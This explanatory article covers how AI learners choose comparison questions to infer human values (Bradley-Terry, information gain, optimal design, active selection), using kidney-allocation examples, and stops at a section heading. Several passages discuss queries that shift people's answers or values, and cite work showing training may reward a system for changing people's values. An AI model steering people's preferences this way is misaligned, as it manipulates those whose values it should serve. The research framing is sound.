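# Designing questions that inform an AI about human values without manipulating them

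## How can a machine learn what someone values by asking questions?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them questions and fitting a model to their answers. Market researchers, auction designers and doctors use it. AI researchers have taken it up because a system that acts on people's behalf needs a description of what they want, and most people can't write one precisely enough for a computer. But they can usually say which of two options they would choose.

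Patients who need a kidney transplant outnumber donor kidneys, so somebody has to decide who gets the next one. Suppose an AI system (the learner) has to learn how one woman, a member of the public on a hospital committee, thinks such choices should be made. It describes two patients to her and asks which should get the only kidney available.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years waiting | 5 | 3 |
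| Dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Life-years gained | 10 | 20 |

This pair is slightly simplified from one used in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which also included each patient's obesity level and expected working hours. Online participants chose A 53 percent of the time.

Any request for human input is a query. A learner can ask a person to compare options, give a rating, demonstrate a task or answer in their own words. Comparisons are popular because they are easy for people to make. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, calls them a "low-effort channel for reward inference".

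Researchers have begun turning such answers into rules for allocating organs. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people to compare patient profiles and turned the answers into weights. They used the weights to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked each participant about 40 questions on heart transplants and computed an allocation policy to match the answers.

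### What the learner is trying to learn

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or behavior, and the learner uses one as its model of what the woman values. The simplest useful kind multiplies each feature of a patient by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = (w₁ × years waiting) + (w₂ × dependents) + (w₃ × life-years gained)

The learner already has the features, but it has to estimate the weights, which are in the person's head if they exist at all. The US system that ranks candidates for lung transplants uses the same form, adding up weighted patient attributes.

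Hardly anyone thinks moral judgment is as simple as a weighted sum. The main reason to use one anyway is that richer models need too many answers. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's values can take any form in which more of a good thing never counts as worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. For weighted sums, the best methods need a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. The simplification doesn't seem to have made their predictions less accurate. Their participants could explain their choices in words, and language models that read the explanations predicted choices no better than the fitted weights did.

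In interviews about kidney allocation, however, half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum of patient features can't reproduce exactly (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others counted dependents only when the dependents, or the patient, were young. A mismatch between the learner's model of how people answer and how they do answer is called misspecification. Using weighted sums introduces some misspecification but lets the learner work with fewer answers.

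Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking whether patient A or B should get a kidney confuses means with ends. They would rather ask people to weigh the results of a whole policy, such as deaths on the waiting list against survival after transplant, and have a computer work out which patients to favor. This changes the features being compared, but the learner still has to infer weights from the comparisons.

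### One answer, worked through

People don't answer like calculators. Someone who leans slightly toward A will sometimes pick B, and the learner has to allow for that. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the two patients score the same, the chance that she picks A is one half. It rises to 73 percent if A is one point ahead and 95 percent if A is three points ahead. Only the difference in scores matters, so a feature on which the patients match, such as age when both are 40, has no effect. Doubling every weight doesn't change how she ranks patients, but it doubles every difference in score, so the model predicts more consistent answers. The weights therefore reflect both what she cares about and how reliably she acts on it.

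Now suppose the learner has narrowed things down to two candidate weightings. (A real learner spreads its bets over a great many, but two are enough for the arithmetic, and the numbers are invented.)

| Candidate | Per year waiting | Per dependent | Per life-year | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents-first | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.182 |
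| Life-years-first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.622 |

The learner has no reason yet to favor either, so each starts at 50 percent. She picks B. Bayes' rule then tells the learner to multiply each starting probability by the chance that the candidate gave to her answer, and to rescale so that the two add up to one:

Dependents-first: 0.5 × 0.182 = 0.091

Life-years-first: 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.311

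New probability of life-years-first: 0.311 / (0.091 + 0.311) = 0.77

The learner's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns after the answers so far. Here the posterior for life-years-first is 77 percent; if she had picked A, it would have dropped to 32 percent. The posterior from one query becomes the starting point for the next, and two more answers that favor life-years-first as strongly as this one would raise it to about 98 percent.

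### Choosing what to ask next

How fast the posterior sharpens depends on which pairs the learner shows her. In another pair from Boerstler and colleagues, one patient has waited five years, has two dependents and would gain 20 years of life. The other has waited three years, has no dependents and would gain five. The first patient is ahead on all three counts, and 99 percent of the choices in the study went that way. The woman is likely to choose the first patient under either candidate weighting, with a probability of 91 percent under life-years-first and 99 percent under the other. When she does, the probability of life-years-first falls only from 50 percent to 48, so her effort has taught the learner almost nothing.

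Random selection is as likely to pick a pair like that as any other. Active selection uses earlier answers to choose the next query, so it would skip this pair in favor of one on which the remaining candidates disagree. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) describe both methods as the same loop, in which the learner shows a pair, records the answer, refits the model, and repeats. The methods differ only in how they pick the pair. Active selection commonly picks the query with the highest expected information gain, which is roughly the predicted drop in the learner's uncertainty.

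The choice of questions matters mainly because people can answer only a limited number. Freedman and colleagues described patients by three attributes with two values each, which makes eight profiles and 28 pairs, so they could ask every participant to judge every pair. The three features in the kidney example, with the values that Boerstler and colleagues used, make 80 profiles and 3,160 pairs. Adding the working hours and obesity levels from Boerstler and colleagues' study raises the count to more than four million pairs.

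People soon tire of answering questions. After pilot tests, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, expected online participants to keep their attention on kidney choices for only 20 to 30 pairs. Reward functions built on neural networks typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, according to Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. They add that each comparison yields at most one bit of information, because the person can give only one of two answers. According to a lecture slide from Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, well-chosen comparisons can save 80 percent of the cost of collecting answers, though a figure from a slide is only a rough guide to the possible savings.

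### What a query can do to the person

All of this assumes that a question measures a value the person already holds, and sometimes it does. One participant in the kidney interviews called years of life the "number one priority" among the features on the screen. If the woman on the committee has long held that view, she picks patient B because of it, and the query has revealed a value.

A query can also cause an answer shift, which is a change in what a person says. Suppose she leans toward patients with dependents, but first reads on the screen that, according to an AI, she cares most about life expectancy. She goes along with it and picks B. Tomorrow, without that line, she would pick A. Chan and colleagues tested something similar with made-up assessments. They found no effect in the first experiment and a modest one in the second. In the third, the clear shift appeared when participants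 were told the assessment was from "expert psychologists" instead of an AI. The researchers measured the effect by choices made in the same sitting, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's values changed.

A value shift is a change in what the person values, one that the query causes and that outlasts the answer. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning about it. Two of them did so over dependents, when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Picture the committee member in that position. She comes in favoring patients with dependents, the query asks her to say why, and as she talks she decides that the rule is unfair to people who have nobody depending on them. She picks B, and next month she would pick B again. (The interviewees spoke to the researchers once, so how long their new opinions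 lasted is anyone's guess.)

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) claims that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". The research it reviews on choosing supports a slightly narrower claim, that making a choice can change later preferences, most often where those preferences were weak or uncertain. Few people have firm views on how to rank kidney patients, though, so this condition is probably easy to meet.

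A value shift usually comes with an answer shift, but an answer can also shift when the underlying value hasn't changed. Neither shift is necessarily bad. The woman who talked herself out of counting dependents, for example, may well prefer her new view.

### Why the learner can't tell the difference

In all three stories, the learner receives only this pair and her answer, B, so its probability for life-years-first rises to 77 percent each time. If the question revealed a value she already held, the learner has moved in the right direction. If the way the screen presented the question swayed her answer but not her values, the learner has moved toward weights she doesn't hold. If the question changed her mind, the learner is right about her values after the question but wrong about her values before it, and its records don't show that the question caused the change.

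More answers alone don't establish what a person values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate a person's reward function from her planner, their term for whatever turns values into behavior, biases included. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and produces the behavior regardless. So a woman who always chooses the patient with more years to gain might value life-years and choose sensibly, or she might value the opposite and always choose against her values. Both accounts fit her answers perfectly, and preferring the simpler one doesn't help because they are about equally simple.

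To learn what someone values from their answers, a machine needs an assumption about how people choose that doesn't come from observing them. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose what they value, with some random error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. But if the screen always pushes the person in the same direction, the errors don't cancel out, and the machine will treat them as part of the person's values. Some models account for more than random error. *Asking Smarter Questions* adds a setting for how much each feature influences a given answer, so that a feature the person ignores can drop out of the calculation. But the machine fixes this setting before it asks the question, so the setting is another assumption about the person.

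Designers can learn more by collecting more than bare choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort the human ratings that companies use to train language models into genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, measurement artifacts, and "non-attitudes", where the person has no preference but answers anyway. To tell these apart, they suggest repeating items later and varying the wording and order. Someone who picks B under three wordings out of four may have a weak preference for B or may just be following the wording, and standard choice models don't separate the two.

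Repeating a question can show that someone's answer has changed, but not why. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) put the same kidney pairs to more than 400 people over several sessions. They couldn't tell from the choices alone whether a person whose answers changed had grown tired, answered at random or reconsidered. They conclude that researchers need to hear people's reasons. That is sensible advice, but in the interviews, being asked for reasons also changed two people's minds about dependents.

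Active selection makes these problems more pressing because each answer also determines what the learner asks next, so one shifted answer can lead it to ask about the wrong distinction. Keswani and colleagues point out in their work on active learning that the method's efficiency depends on stable preferences, limited noise and a model of the right form. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that common training methods assume one fixed reward function per person, and that where people's values can change, those methods may reward a system for changing them. Anyone who builds a learner to ask the most informative questions therefore needs to find out both how many answers the method saves and how the questions it selects affect the answers and the people who give them.

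## What makes one question more informative than another?

Each question a learner asks is a small experiment, and the field of statistics called optimal experimental design offers methods for choosing experiments before running them. It grew out of farm trials in the early twentieth century, when Ronald Fisher and others worked out how to arrange plots so that a harvest would reveal as much as possible. The standard criterion in active preference learning comes from Lindley (1956), *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, which used Claude Shannon's measure of information from communication theory to score experiments. Lindley had in mind experiments meant "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Fifty years ago the calculations were still mostly out of reach, according to a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), *Optimal experimental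 design*, but faster computers have made them practical.

### Expected information gain

Lindley's score starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90 percent chance 0.47 bits and a 99 percent chance 0.08. The expected information gain of a query is the learner's entropy about the person's weights before the query, minus the entropy it expects to have afterwards:

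gain = H(weights) − H(weights, given the answer)

Calculating this directly means working out a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query. There is an easier way. The total uncertainty about the weights and the answer together is the same whichever of them the learner finds out first, so

H(answer) + H(weights, given the answer) = H(weights) + H(answer, given the weights)

Moving two terms across gives

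gain = H(answer) − H(answer, given the weights)

H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(answer, given the weights) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her weights exactly, averaged over the candidate weights. It stands for the person's own uncertainty when she answers. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that a learner using this formula looks for questions whose answers it can't predict but the person can give confidently.

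Three queries show how the subtraction works. In each, the learner has two equally likely hypotheses about the person.

| Query | Chance of A, hypothesis 1 | Chance of A, hypothesis 2 | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clean split | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Partial split | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

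For the partial split, the learner expects A with probability 0.7 (the average of 0.9 and 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The person's uncertainty is 0.47 bits under one hypothesis and 1 bit under the other, or 0.73 bits on average. The coin flip is as unpredictable to the learner as the clean split, but the person would choose at random under either hypothesis, so her answer carries no information about her weights.

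By the same arithmetic, the pair that the woman on the kidney committee saw, with one dependent against ten extra years of life, is worth 0.15 bits for telling apart her two candidate weightings. The pair on which 99 percent of choices agreed is worth 0.03 bits. A better query would describe two patients who have waited equally long, one with two dependents and five years to gain, the other with no dependents and 20 years to gain. She would have a 95 percent chance of picking the patient with dependents under the dependents-first weighting, and a 29 percent chance under life-years-first. That query is worth 0.37 bits, more than twice as much as the pair she saw.

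A person's errors depend on the question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she answers reliably when she values one option much more than the other, and less so as the two get closer. If her error were the same on every question, like that of a thermometer with the same error on every reading, her own uncertainty would be constant and the learner could ignore it. The learner could then ask whichever question had the answer it found hardest to predict, a strategy that Huan and colleagues call maximum entropy sampling.

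### Fisher information and the pull of near-ties

Fisher information, an older approach, doesn't need probabilities over hypotheses. It measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the unknown quantity changes slightly. The sharper the change, the more precisely we can estimate that quantity from the data.

For a comparison, let d be the gap in reward between A and B, and let p be the chance that the person picks A. Record her answer as 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of the log-probability of her answer with respect to d is simply the answer minus p. Fisher information is the average of that slope squared, and the average squared distance between an answer and its expected value is a variance:

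information about d = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when the person is evenly torn, 0.09 when she would pick A nine times in ten, and 0.01 when she would pick A 99 times in 100. So one answer to a near-tie gives as much information about the reward gap as 25 answers to the 99-in-100 pair. Exam designers use the same formula. Stanford's lecture slides describe the best test item for a student as one she has an even chance of getting right. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

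The learner wants the weights, though, and not the gap itself. Since the gap is the sum of each weight times the difference between the patients on that feature, the information about the weights is

p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

where x is the list of feature differences and x xᵀ is the table of all their products. (With a single weight it is just x squared.) Two identical patients are a perfect tie, but x is zero, so the query is useless. The most useful near-ties are between patients who differ a lot on paper and come out even overall, such as one with many dependents against one with many years to gain. With only one feature there is nothing to balance, and making the options closer in value also makes them more alike. The best compromise is then a pair that the person would decide the same way about 92 percent of the time, which is hardly a near-tie.

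Information from separate answers adds up. The inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so a good set of queries makes that inverse small. But a matrix can be small in several ways, and the statistician Jack Kiefer gave the main ones letters in 1958:

- D-optimal designs minimize the determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie.
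- A-optimal designs minimize the average variance of the weights.
- E-optimal designs minimize the variance of whichever combination of weights the answers estimate worst.

These criteria can rank plans differently. The table compares three invented plans for estimating two weights. The errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, so the determinant is the product of the variances.

| Plan | Variance, dependents | Variance, life-years | Product (D) | Average (A) | Worst (E) |
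|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dependents | 0.5 | 6.0 | **3.0** | 3.25 | 6.0 |
| Mixed | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | **2.25** | 3.5 |
| Even | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 | **2.4** |

D-optimality favors the plan that neglects life-years, but its ranking doesn't depend on the units used. Measuring life in decades instead of years multiplies that weight's variance by 100 in every plan. The products all grow by the same factor, so the D ranking stays the same, while the A and E rankings can change. Few people would want the choice of questions to depend on whether life is measured in years or decades. Shen and colleagues give more practical reasons for preferring D-optimality in training language models. It avoids inverting a large matrix, and the designer doesn't have to list in advance which cases the model should predict well.

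D-optimality is also closely related to information gain. The two criteria choose the same queries when answers are numbers that depend linearly on the weights, and both the errors and the prior beliefs are normally distributed. For comparisons, they agree only approximately. In Stanford's slides, the D-optimal score for adding one comparison is log(1 + p(1 − p) × v), where p is the predicted probability that the first option is preferred and v is the learner's current variance for the reward gap between the two options. A query scores well if the learner expects a close call and is uncertain about the reward gap. Asking about a very similar pair straight afterwards scores lower, because the first answer has already reduced v.

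The learner needs p to find a near-tie, but p depends on the weights it is trying to learn. It can plug in its best guess and update the guess after each answer, plan for the worst case, or average over a prior. Plugging in a guess ignores how wrong the guess may be. When the reward function is a neural network, the calculation also treats a curved function as straight near the current estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, notes that nobody has fully studied how good that approximation is.

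### Volume removal, and how it goes wrong

Robotics researchers used to favor a different score, called volume removal. The idea is that each answer rules out some of the possible reward functions, and the best query rules out the most. When the woman on the committee picked patient B, the probabilities of her two candidate weightings, before rescaling, added up to 0.402. The answer had therefore removed 0.598 of the total. The learner doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over both, and for a query with two options the result is

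volume removed = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the learner's own predictions. This is highest, at 0.5, when the learner thinks A and B equally likely. Nothing in the formula depends on why it thinks so.

Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that volume removal can favor uninformative questions. The coin flip and the clean split both score 0.5, although the coin flip provides no information and the clean split provides 0.53 bits. The partial split scores only 0.42, so volume removal ranks it below the coin flip even though it is more informative. They prove that even a query with two identical options gets the maximum score. In their more realistic example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 meters per second. It asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, which divides the range in half, but hardly anybody could answer.

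Volume removal had worked well enough in practice. One explanation is that the query it scores highest is so hard to find that computers usually get stuck on another one, which happens to be more informative.

There are formal grounds for saying that volume removal doesn't measure information. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, lists minimal requirements for any such measure, including that an experiment should score zero if its results are unrelated to the unknown quantity. Volume removal gives such an experiment the maximum score, so it would even reward a learner for replacing the person's answer with a coin toss.

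Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. Identical options score zero, the lowest possible value, and the method needs no more computation. In user studies, Bıyık and colleagues asked each participant 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. Fifteen people took part in driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier to answer in every setting. In the two simulations, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart.

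The team also tried adding an "About Equal" button. Their model assumes a smallest difference that people notice, and at the setting they used, it predicts that a person facing an exact tie presses the button 46 percent of the time. That is enough to stop questions with identical options from scoring highest under volume removal, but learning was faster with information gain, with or without the button.

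Entropy sampling, one of the methods that Shen and colleagues tested for language models, makes the same mistake as volume removal. It picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50/50, so it accounts only for the learner's uncertainty.

Information gain rules out ties that every hypothesis predicts, but it can still favor other near-ties. Late in the questioning, the remaining hypotheses are similar. Two of them may put the reward gap at +0.2 and −0.2 for one pair, and at 2.4 and 2.0 for another. They disagree by 0.4 points on both pairs, but the near-tie gives 0.007 bits and the clear choice 0.003. So a learner that starts with easy questions tends to move toward hard ones. Under the same model, those are also the questions where a small push changes the answer most.

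The repair also depends on the learner's model of the person. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which may differ from the uncertainty she feels. If two patients differ greatly in reward but their descriptions are long and confusing, the model predicts a confident answer when she may be guessing. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of this model limits how well their method works.

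### Looking ahead, and stopping

The learner described so far picks each query as if it were the last, an approach statisticians call greedy or myopic. The alternative is to plan a policy, a rule that chooses each query based on the answers so far while allowing for the queries still to come. The best next question can then depend on how many are left.

Suppose the patient profiles list "dependents" and the learner could ask the woman whether she counts elderly parents. Her answer reveals nothing about how much weight she gives to dependents, so a greedy learner that scores only information about the weights would score the question zero. A learner that plans ahead would score it higher because her answer makes later comparisons easier to interpret.

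Finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Nearly everyone therefore selects greedily, choosing the question that looks best at each step, and hopes that the results are not much worse. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that they wouldn't be, based on the fact that information gain has diminishing returns over any fixed set of questions. The longer journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), dropped the guarantee. The returns need not diminish when each question depends on the previous answers, as it does in active selection. Volume removal does come with a guarantee for greedy selection, but only about the volume removed, which a learner can maximize by asking useless questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference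 Learning* (2026) proposes a new design objective with a bound on the number of answers needed that adapts to how hard the particular problem is.

A learner also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues assign each query a cost, which can represent the person's time or how hard the query is to interpret. The learner subtracts this cost from the query's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every remaining query. In one experiment, they assigned lower costs to queries whose options differed mainly on a single feature.

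Suppose a learner starts at 50/50 between two hypotheses and keeps asking clean-split questions, each with an independent chance of error, as long as the next one is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits. The first question is expected to provide 0.53 bits. Its answer raises one hypothesis to 90 percent, which lowers the expected information from the second question to 0.21 bits. If the second answer agrees with the first, that hypothesis reaches 99 percent, and the learner stops because a third question would be expected to provide only 0.03 bits. If the second answer disagrees, the learner returns to 50/50 and keeps asking.

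The paper presents this rule as optimal, but the proof compares stopping with asking a list of later questions fixed in advance. A learner that can choose its follow-up after hearing an answer may do better by continuing, because the answer to a question that isn't worth asking on its own can show which question to ask next. The rule also requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, which is awkward because a bit counts the same whether or not it is about something that matters.

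### Learning only what affects the decision

Decision theorists would measure a question by its value of information instead of in bits. The value of information is how much the answer improves a decision on average. Suppose a hospital will adopt one of two allocation policies, and the learner is 95 percent sure that the woman is life-years-first. A clean-split question would still provide 0.12 bits. But even the surprising answer would only lower the learner's confidence to 68 percent, so the hospital would adopt the same policy either way and the question's value would be zero.

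This argument is incomplete, because two surprising answers in a row would cut the probability of life-years-first to 19 percent and change the policy. A greedy learner that valued only changed decisions would never ask the first question, since one answer wouldn't change the policy. Information gain also counts partial progress, which is a decent reason to use it even when knowledge isn't the goal.

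A learner that maximizes information about the weights will also waste questions on finding out whether they should all be doubled, which wouldn't change how the person ranks patients. With many features, it may ask questions to settle disagreements that hardly matter. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that information gain can come to favor outcomes with little data, where the hypotheses disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

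*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose which differences between reward functions matter to the acquisition function, the rule that scores candidate queries. The designer supplies a measure of how similar two reward functions are in their effects, for instance whether they rank outcomes the same way. For each candidate query, the learner computes the posterior that each possible answer would produce and the average similarity of two reward functions drawn at random from it. It asks the query with the highest expected similarity. Once all the plausible reward functions behave alike, more questions add nothing, even if the weights remain uncertain. Information gain is the special case in which the measure rewards reducing uncertainty about the weights themselves.

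They tested this with simulated people in three settings where the learner asked about one kind of case and then had to judge another. One used made-up data with 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the new cases. In another, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the learned reward had to work on a different model of arm. In the third, the learner inferred what makes a good comment on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and applied that to a philosophy forum. The new method beat information gain in all three, by up to 85 percent. On Reddit, though, the version that targeted predicted answers ended up matching rankings better than the version that targeted rankings. The researchers suspect that greedy selection may be the cause.

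Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method that targets costly mistakes. It looks for two plausible reward functions such that acting on either would turn out badly if the other were true, and asks the person to choose between the best behavior under each. The question is appealing, but finding it requires the computer to work out the best behavior for any reward function, which is often too hard.

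In some medical problems, the decision that the questions should inform is known from the start. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, study the choice between two kinds of drug for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists, which each help with some symptoms and worsen others. Clinicians compare outcome profiles covering 13 symptoms and complications, without seeing which drug produced them. For each type of patient, the learner estimates the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome on one drug to the outcome on the other. If that probability is above one half, the first drug is the better choice. A query is useful only as far as it improves this estimate, so it isn't worth asking clinicians about a trade-off between two symptoms that both drugs affect equally.

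On data partly simulated from a real group of patients, this criterion led to better treatment choices than the usual ones for the same number of queries. It still doesn't quite measure the value of information, because it favors learning that a probability is 0.9 and not 0.8 even when the prescription would stay the same. Targeting of this kind is also less common than one might expect. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that recent designs for collecting preferences mainly target the preferences or the reward model, not the system to be trained with them.

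Choosing questions to inform a particular decision requires someone to specify beforehand which decisions matter. If a learner's questions cover only levodopa and its rival, the answers may be of little help in a decision about a third drug.

### The assumption they all share

All of these criteria depend on the assumption that asking a question doesn't change what it measures. Huan and colleagues explicitly state that they always assume the prior doesn't depend on the choice of experiment. Ellis and colleagues make the same assumption in their derivation when they treat the weights as independent of the query, given the earlier answers. Information gain also depends on it, because the formula subtracts uncertainty after the answer from uncertainty before it, and the difference measures learning only if both refer to the same weights.

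The assumption is reasonable for most of the experiments the field was built on. For example, choosing where to put a pollution sensor doesn't move the source of the pollution. The mathematics of sequential design allows some things to change between experiments, such as the position of a moving sensor, but the unknown parameters have to stay the same.

With people, a second condition is that the answer depends only on the options and the person's weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* points out that the Bradley-Terry model does not account for where the person's attention goes. A query can direct that attention. Suppose the screen describes a clean-split pair in a way that emphasizes life expectancy. The learner's model still gives a dependents-first person a 10 percent chance of choosing the patient with more years to gain, but the emphasis has raised the actual chance to 60 percent. The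 learner still scores the query at 0.53 bits, because it computes the score entirely from its model, and the score would be the same if the emphasis had changed the person's values. Six times in ten, that person's answer then raises the learner's confidence in the wrong weights from 50 percent to 90 percent.

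## How many questions does active selection save?

Compared with random selection, active selection more than halves the number of questions in some simulations, saves none in others, and occasionally requires more. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, and most of the answers come from simulated people. A simulated person is a short program with a reward function. It scores both options, adds random error and picks one. Researchers know the true reward function, so they can measure how far the learner is from it, and they can ask the program a thousand questions. But the program's errors are usually the kind that the learner's model assumes, which favors any method that relies on that model.

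### Early robot experiments

An early example is *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, which Dorsa Sadigh and three colleagues published in 2017. Their learner used volume removal to generate its own comparisons. Later researchers also adopted their measure of success, alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.

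In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues used alignment to compare volume removal with information gain. They simulated 100 people in four tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching past obstacles. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions did.

Their user studies compared two active methods and included no random questions, so they can't show how many questions either method saves. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants saw the best behavior according to each learned reward function. They preferred the behavior that came from information gain, which supports that method over the other.

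### Savings with simulated people

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, from September 2026, compares the number of questions its method needs with a random baseline. It deals with assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which people wear to help them walk. Wearers have to try a setting to judge it, so the researchers allow two minutes per comparison. The learner has to work out both how each setting affects the wearer's body and how much the wearer values each effect. The main simulation had eight such effects and 30 simulated wearers. The table gives the number of questions the learner needed before its error rate in predicting new preferences fell to 10 percent.

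| How the learner chose queries | Queries needed | Time at two minutes each | Saving over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours | |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours | 41% |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours | 57% |

Boundary lookahead is the researchers' own method. The learner first lists the settings it can't yet rank against the current one. For each setting it might try next, it considers the possible effects and answers, then works out how its estimates would change in each case and how much uncertainty would remain across the whole list. It tries the setting that should leave the least uncertainty, whereas plain information gain scores only the next comparison.

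A saving of 57 percent is well short of the 80 percent on Stanford's lecture slide, and it still leaves 14 hours of wearing the device. The number of queries needed also depends heavily on the test. The 10 percent target applied to a mixture of clear choices and near-ties. When the researchers tested only on pairs with at least a moderate reward gap, boundary lookahead reached the target after about 50 queries. Dropping the hardest pairs cut the number of queries by about 88 percent, a larger proportion than any selection method saved.

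Information gain wasn't always better than random selection. It did worse on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and it needed more queries when the simulation included the most effects. Every method needed more queries when answers were noisier, but the relative advantage of the active methods grew.

Well-chosen questions also couldn't make up for a model of the wrong form. The simulated wearers' reward functions were curved, and a learner that used a weighted sum stayed above 10 percent error even with boundary lookahead. Leaving out an effect that the wearer cared about raised the error sharply, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Half of the people in the kidney interviews used rules that a weighted sum can't reproduce, so a learner that models them with one could have the same problem even if it asks excellent questions.

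A learner can also save questions by having better ones to choose from. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether its customer minds it driving over grass. If no route on the current map crosses grass, asking the customer to compare two routes won't tell it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) lets the learner change the map. The learner draws several plausible weightings from its posterior, plans the best route under each, and looks for the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It also searches for a layout, perhaps one with gravel in place of grass, on which the best pair would be even more informative.

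In tests with ten simulated customers on small grids and simplified street networks, this learner converged within 15 queries. The next best method did not always converge, and took about 25 queries when it did. That method also used information gain, but chose from a fixed set of random routes, so the saving of about 40 percent is relative to another active method.

Planning routes from plausible weightings wasn't enough by itself. On new grid maps, the full method's routes fell 0.7 percent short of the best possible reward. Without the altered maps, the shortfall was 4.5 percent, about the same as for the method with random routes. On real street maps, the full method's advantage wasn't statistically significant.

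When a robot is still learning to move, the useful questions change as it improves. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for comparisons mainly between movements the robot currently tends to make, since advice about movements it never makes does little to improve it. From those comparisons, the learner picks the ones where three neural networks disagree most about the likely answer. It then groups similar comparisons and asks one from each group, so that a batch doesn't repeat the same question.

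They tested this on seven simulated tasks with scripted answers. For opening a door, the learner needed about 2,760 queries to match rival methods that used almost their whole budget. The paper gives that budget as 5,000 queries in the text and 4,000 in the chart, so the saving is between 30 and 45 percent. On the other six tasks, every method had the same budget, and the new method produced the best robot on five of them. The rivals were all published methods for learning from comparisons and did not include plain random selection.

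Some of this gain came from timing. Because the learner skipped near-duplicates, it asked fewer questions per session and spread them over more of the robot's training. When Feng and colleagues gave the competing methods a similar schedule on a walking task, all of them improved, though the new method still outperformed them.

### When random questions do as well

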